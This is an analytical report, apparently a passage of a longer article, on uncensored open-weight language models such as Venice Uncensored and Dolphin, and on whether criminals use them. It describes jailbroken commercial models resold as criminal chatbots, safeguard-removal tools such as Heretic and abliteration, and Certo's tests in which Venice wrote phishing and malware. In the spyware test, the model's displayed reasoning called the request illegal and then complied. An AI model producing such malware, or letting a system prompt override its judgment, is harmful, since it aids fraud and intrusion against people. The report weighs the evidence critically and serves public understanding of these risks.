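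These numbers are rough. GPT-5 sorted everything in a single pass, and 10a Labs didn't check its decisions against human judgments or measure how often it was wrong. The firm counted repositories, so the same weights can appear several times. The count leaves out private projects and the main Chinese sites. Other searches give different totals. 10a Labs notes that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a paper on criminal use, identified about 11,000 uncensored models by analyzing links between them.

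The classifier labelled 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware, or to exploit the missing safeguards. It labelled the rest ambiguous. The malicious category includes hacking tools, which can look the same whether a criminal or a hired security tester runs them. The 25% figure also covers only published projects, so it is weak evidence of how most people use these models.

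Dolphin models power 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command and includes Dolphin in its standard catalogue. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications also began to climb in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. So Dolphin's lead probably reflects convenience more than a low refusal rate. Huihui-ai's models power only 109 applications, but those have more GitHub stars (similar to likes) in total than any other group of applications whose model 10a Labs could identify.

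The Venice Edition accounts for a small part of Dolphin's reach. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories that use either the model or Venice's API, but the API also serves more than a hundred other models, so some of the 77 may not use Venice Uncensored. The model is more clearly popular with repackagers, who made 73 redistributions of it, about 30 times the average for an uncensored model, even though it is larger than most. The most common size in the study is 3 to 8 billion parameters, which fits on a laptop.

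Compression makes these models easier to run at home, and more than half of those Sokhansanj identified used GGUF, a format designed for consumer hardware. But the full-precision and 16-bit versions were still the most downloaded, so the number of copies in each format reflects repackagers' choices more than users'.

### The competition in 2026

After a demonstration for members of Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that software of this kind was available on "kind of the black market". The public radio station WYSU (2026) pointed out that people can download the models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public websites. A company that wants an uncensored model can now run Heretic on a strong new open-weight model, or use a version that somebody else has already edited, instead of commissioning one.

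Venice also offers uncensored versions of Chinese models. By the time of the 10a Labs study, it was selling GLM 4.7 Flash Heretic, a Chinese model altered with the Heretic program, alongside Venice Uncensored. Its current default is an abliterated DeepSeek model. This follows a wider shift toward Chinese models, which were the starting point for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and for 43% to 55% in each quarter since spring 2025. Mistral's models now account for a fairly small share of uncensored models.

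Most uncensored models come from individuals, and 61% of the producers in the 10a Labs study had published only one. Venice Uncensored is unusual because a company paid for it and offered it to ordinary users. They could use it on a website, without installing software such as Ollama. In August 2025, according to Bankless, anyone could send it 25 messages a day without giving an email address or creating an account.

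Venice and Dolphin cannot withdraw the 2025 version because others have redistributed it. 10a Labs counted 73 redistributions, which must contain the older weights because it finished collecting its data in early March 2026, a month before version 1.2 appeared. The Hugging Face account of Triangle104, one of the repackagers, is gone, but copies from others remain.

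## What misuse has been reported, and what do the reports show?

In spring 2025 Certo, a company that sells phone-security software, asked Venice.ai for a phishing email and several kinds of malware, and Venice supplied all of them. Certo also found people promoting the service on hacking forums. Most later coverage of criminals and Venice goes back to this one investigation.

Taylor describes the tests for Certo in *Unleashed AI*. The phishing email imitated a bank alert and had none of the usual grammar mistakes. The malware requests were for ransomware (which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment), a program that records keystrokes, and a phone app that secretly listens through the microphone. Venice provided the ransomware code along with a warning about using it ethically.

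In the spyware test, Venice displayed the model's reasoning before its answer. In that reasoning, the model described the request as illegal and unethical but concluded that its instructions required it to comply.

Venice complied with all four requests, which shows that it would write such things. Four requests are too few to estimate how often it refused, because zero refusals in four is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 49%, by the same formula as the intervals above. Taylor calls the code functional but doesn't report running it on a test machine or checking whether antivirus software caught it. Taylor also writes that ChatGPT would have refused the spyware request, but doesn't report that anyone at Certo tested this.

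Certo has an interest in the result. In an advertisement within its article, Certo says that Venice makes malicious apps easy to build and that "Certo makes it easy to detect them". That is a reason to want more detail than Taylor gives, though it doesn't make the tests wrong.

The evidence from hacking forums is more limited. Taylor quotes a few posts and shows a screenshot of one, and they mostly repeat Venice's own slogans about privacy and censorship. Taylor doesn't count the posts or connect any of them to a crime. The posts show that people on the forums were interested in Venice, but not what they did with it.

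### Which model did Certo test?

Taylor does not name a model. Certo had published its findings by 20 May 2025, when Infosecurity Magazine covered them in *Uncensored AI Tool Raises Cybersecurity Alarms* (2025). Venice had introduced Venice Uncensored in its update for 28 April to 5 May, so the model was at most about three weeks old when the article appeared, and Certo must have run its tests some time earlier. Venice was also still offering DeepSeek R1, which it planned to remove from the chat by 30 May, according to the *Venice.ai Change Log*.

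The displayed reasoning makes it unlikely that Certo used Venice Uncensored. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and Venice sold a separate one, which Bankless identifies as Qwen QwQ 32B, available only to subscribers. DeepSeek R1 also displayed its reasoning, according to The Bitcoin Pulse's *Venice.ai* (2025), a user's month-by-month review of the service. Three days after the Infosecurity Magazine story, GBHackers On Security's *Venice.ai's Unrestricted Access Sparks Concerns Over AI-Driven Cyber Threats* gave DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B as examples of Venice's text models. However, Certo may have used different models for different requests, and an ordinary model can write out its reasoning if instructed to.

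Certo's report is therefore evidence about the Venice.ai service in spring 2025, and it doesn't establish anything about Venice Uncensored. Judging by its low refusal rate in other tests, the model would probably have answered the same requests. If Certo did use it, that was the original version. According to The Bitcoin Pulse, version 1.1 dates from July 2025 and has "better tone control and ethical reasoning".

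Venice's system prompt may explain Certo's results better than any model's training does. The Bitcoin Pulse reports that in March 2025 Venice adjusted its system prompts to reduce excessive censorship by Qwen and Mistral models. That would fit the reasoning Certo saw, in which the model complied because it had been instructed to. If so, ordinary open-weight models on Venice could produce malware before Venice had an uncensored model of its own.

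The $18 price also needs correcting. It was the monthly price of Venice's Pro subscription, which Certo would have needed to use a reasoning model. By August 2025, Venice Uncensored was available without that subscription.

### What later reports added

KnowBe4's *New Unrestricted AI Tool Can Assist in Cybercrime* (2025) quotes Certo at length and adds no tests. KnowBe4 sells security training, and the passage it highlights is about the need to educate users. CPO Magazine's *Black Hat Hackers Have Their First “Brand Name” AI Chatbot in Venice.ai* describes the same malware, but in more restrained terms than its title suggests. It calls Venice's help with malware rudimentary and notes that Venice doesn't market itself to criminals. It also describes Venice's models as jailbroken versions of commercial ones, whereas Certo correctly described them as open-source.

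OffSeq's *LLM for creating phishing tool*, an entry in a feed of security threats, is based on a single Reddit question. OffSeq found no evidence of active exploitation.

Web and news searches in December 2026 found no prosecution or lawsuit naming Venice over the misuse of its models. The searches didn't cover court databases, so there could be a case that no journalist noticed. The American federal cases that Court Watch describes are against the large AI companies, including a family's lawsuit against Google over a man's suicide.

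### Where criminals get their models

Taylor compares Venice with WormGPT, a chatbot that a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, Rafael Morais, sold on HackForums in 2023. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that licences cost 500 to 5,000 euros and that Morais said about 200 customers had paid. Morais said WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download for free, and that it was no different from "any other uncensored AI" except for its large dataset. A security company called a phishing email written by WormGPT "remarkably persuasive", though two of Krebs' readers thought it was full of red flags.

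The first advertisement for WormGPT promised help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". After bad publicity, its sellers said they were "uncensored, not blackhat" and began to advertise privacy. Morais also blocked some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, but still told forum members that the product would write malware that antivirus programs couldn't detect. Venice, by contrast, has sold privacy and free expression to the general public from the start. Still, WormGPT's history shows that a seller's description of a chatbot as merely "uncensored" is poor evidence of what its customers want it for.

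In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho survey the criminal AI market at the end of 2025. They found that most services sold to criminals as uncensored models are commercial models that have been jailbroken, meaning prompted in a way that gets them to answer what they would normally refuse. Xanthorox, for example, claimed to run its own uncensored model, but their analysis suggests that it passed requests to one or more mainstream models, such as Google's.

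In 2026, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that Kriminal, a chatbot marketed directly to cybercriminals, resells access to xAI's Grok.

| Service | Year of report | Price | What it reportedly runs on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WormGPT | 2023 | €500 to €5,000 per licence | GPT-J 6B, a free open-weight model |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | $300 a month | Probably Gemini or other commercial models |
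| KawaiiGPT | 2025 | Free | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 |
| Kriminal | 2026 | Five subscription tiers | Grok |
| Venice.ai | 2025 | Free, or $18 a month | Open-weight models |

Ciancaglini and Sancho acknowledge that criminals can download uncensored models from Hugging Face and run them privately, but judge that none is as powerful as the Gemini-based Xanthorox. They mention neither Venice nor Venice Uncensored in their account of criminal chatbots or in their list of five malware programs that call an AI model while running. Three of those programs used models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic through the companies' own services, so the company can disable the malware by cancelling its access key.

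Some sellers may really use uncensored models. *Uncovering Nytheon AI* (Simonovich, 2025) describes a platform offering several of them. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, September 2026) reports on another subscription service, Luciferus, which can generate malware. But similar claims were made about Xanthorox, so a seller's description isn't enough to establish which model a service runs.

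### What people build with uncensored models

For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Zilong Lin and three colleagues collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face and drew a network linking each one to the models and training data it was built from. They labelled some by hand as censored or uncensored, then trained a program to classify the rest from their descriptions and connections. For instance, a model fine-tuned on a toxic dataset is probably uncensored even if its developer doesn't say so.

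The program identified 11,598 uncensored models. About three-quarters were compressed copies, which leaves roughly 2,950 others. The total also includes base models that were never trained to refuse requests, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most popular, with almost 20 million downloads. The download figures therefore greatly overstate the demand for models like Dolphin's.

The researchers found that services built on these models offered erotic role-play more often than hacking help. Of 52 websites, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code, with some offering more than one service. Among 229 applications on GitHub, the researchers classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs' classifier gave a figure of 25%, using a category that included hacking tools.

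They also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications such as WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a model at home for free, which undercuts the sellers.

One older Dolphin model ran on six of the websites. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, offered two others under new names that hid their origin. Journalists had reported that Muah.AI users wrote prompts describing child sexual abuse, and the service had begun to remove such prompts.

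Neither Venice nor Venice Uncensored appears in the paper. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the model, because the paper's data ends on 1 July 2025, less than three weeks after Dolphin published the weights.

### Why Venice may be missing from the evidence

According to SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware*, most knowledge of how criminals use AI comes from the AI companies' own investigators, and occasionally from victims who find traces of AI use after an attack. The paper calls the resulting understanding "severely limited".

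Anthropic (2025) published case studies of criminals who used Claude for schemes such as a romance-scam bot and a shop for stolen card details. Digital Journal's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) reported on another set of Anthropic's findings. In one case, a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude Code to build a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards.

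Venice can't publish reports like these if it keeps no conversations. The long list of reported crimes involving Claude and the lack of any involving Venice are therefore weak evidence of how much criminals use Venice.

Faridi (2026), in *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime*, reports that an index of AI use in cryptocurrency crime rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. The index comes from TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing such crime. It covers AI use in general, so it can't show whether the criminals needed an uncensored model.

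### Does open access add to the risk?

Critics argue that cheap, unrestricted chatbots let people commit crimes they previously lacked the skill for. Katalin Parti, a cybercrime researcher at Virginia Tech whom Taylor quotes, expects both organized scammers and amateurs working alone to misuse AI tools. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* makes a similar argument about Luciferus.

The price has fallen, from at least 500 euros for WormGPT to nothing for Venice Uncensored. The evidence that less skill is needed is much weaker. To test that claim, researchers could give beginners the same task with Venice, with ChatGPT and with only a search engine, and compare the results. Certo made no such comparison. A beginner with Certo's phishing email would still need a fake website, a list of addresses and a way past spam filters. SentinelOne concludes that AI speeds up ransomware operations but does not transform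 them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that some criminals remain sceptical of AI, and that many of the claims criminals make about it are unvalidated.

Defenders reply that the help is available anyway. One of Krebs' readers argued in 2023 that most types of malware were already on GitHub and that a quick search would turn up a dozen uncensored models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* also reports that such models are easy to find, but that the larger and generally better ones need more powerful computers. Venice adds some convenience by running the model for its users, who therefore don't need such computers.

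Ordinary models also refuse less reliably than Certo's comparison with ChatGPT implies. Lin's team put 55 harmful questions to 84 uncensored models and 22 censored ones. The uncensored models answered 89% of the malware questions and 79% of those about fraud, while the censored ones answered 30% and 25%. The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some of these replies may have been useless. Still, a persistent user could probably get some help from a censored model by asking again or trying another one, so uncensoring matters more for people who would give up after the first refusal.

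A criminal is less likely to get caught using a service that keeps no conversations, which is a reason to choose it even if its model is worse. The claim that rival models are just as available doesn't account for this, though a model running at home offers the same protection.

Security testers have good reason to want models that don't refuse. SecurityWeek's *WhiteRabbitNeo* describes an uncensored model trained to find weaknesses in software and write code that exploits them, which testers need to do before attackers can. But Cisco Talos calls WhiteRabbitNeo popular among cybercriminals, and Lin's team found it in forum listings. Both groups ask for the same code, so a model can't reliably distinguish them by the request.

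The argument that uncensored models help fiction writers has a similar problem. Developers tagged or described 2,369 of the models in Lin's study as suitable for adult storytelling and 3,446 for adult role-play, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity, so demand for fiction that mainstream models refuse to write is plainly large. But about 29 of the 37 role-play websites offered characters for acting out child sexual abuse. That harm requires no technical skill, so the argument about lowering barriers to hacking doesn't address it.

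Venice Uncensored was already a modest hacking tool in 2025 and is now outdated. OpenRouter gives its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, so it has no information about software flaws discovered since then unless someone supplies the details. By August 2026, the *Venice.ai Change Log* listed Claude Fable 5.1, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the service's models. Claude refuses some requests, but Venice's abliterated DeepSeek model is also uncensored and is far larger than Venice Uncensored, which has 24 billion parameters. An attacker looking for uncensored help with a difficult intrusion therefore has little reason to choose the smaller model.

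A convincing phishing email doesn't require a recent model, so Venice Uncensored is probably as useful to scammers now as it was at launch. But so are thousands of other models that anyone can download for free.
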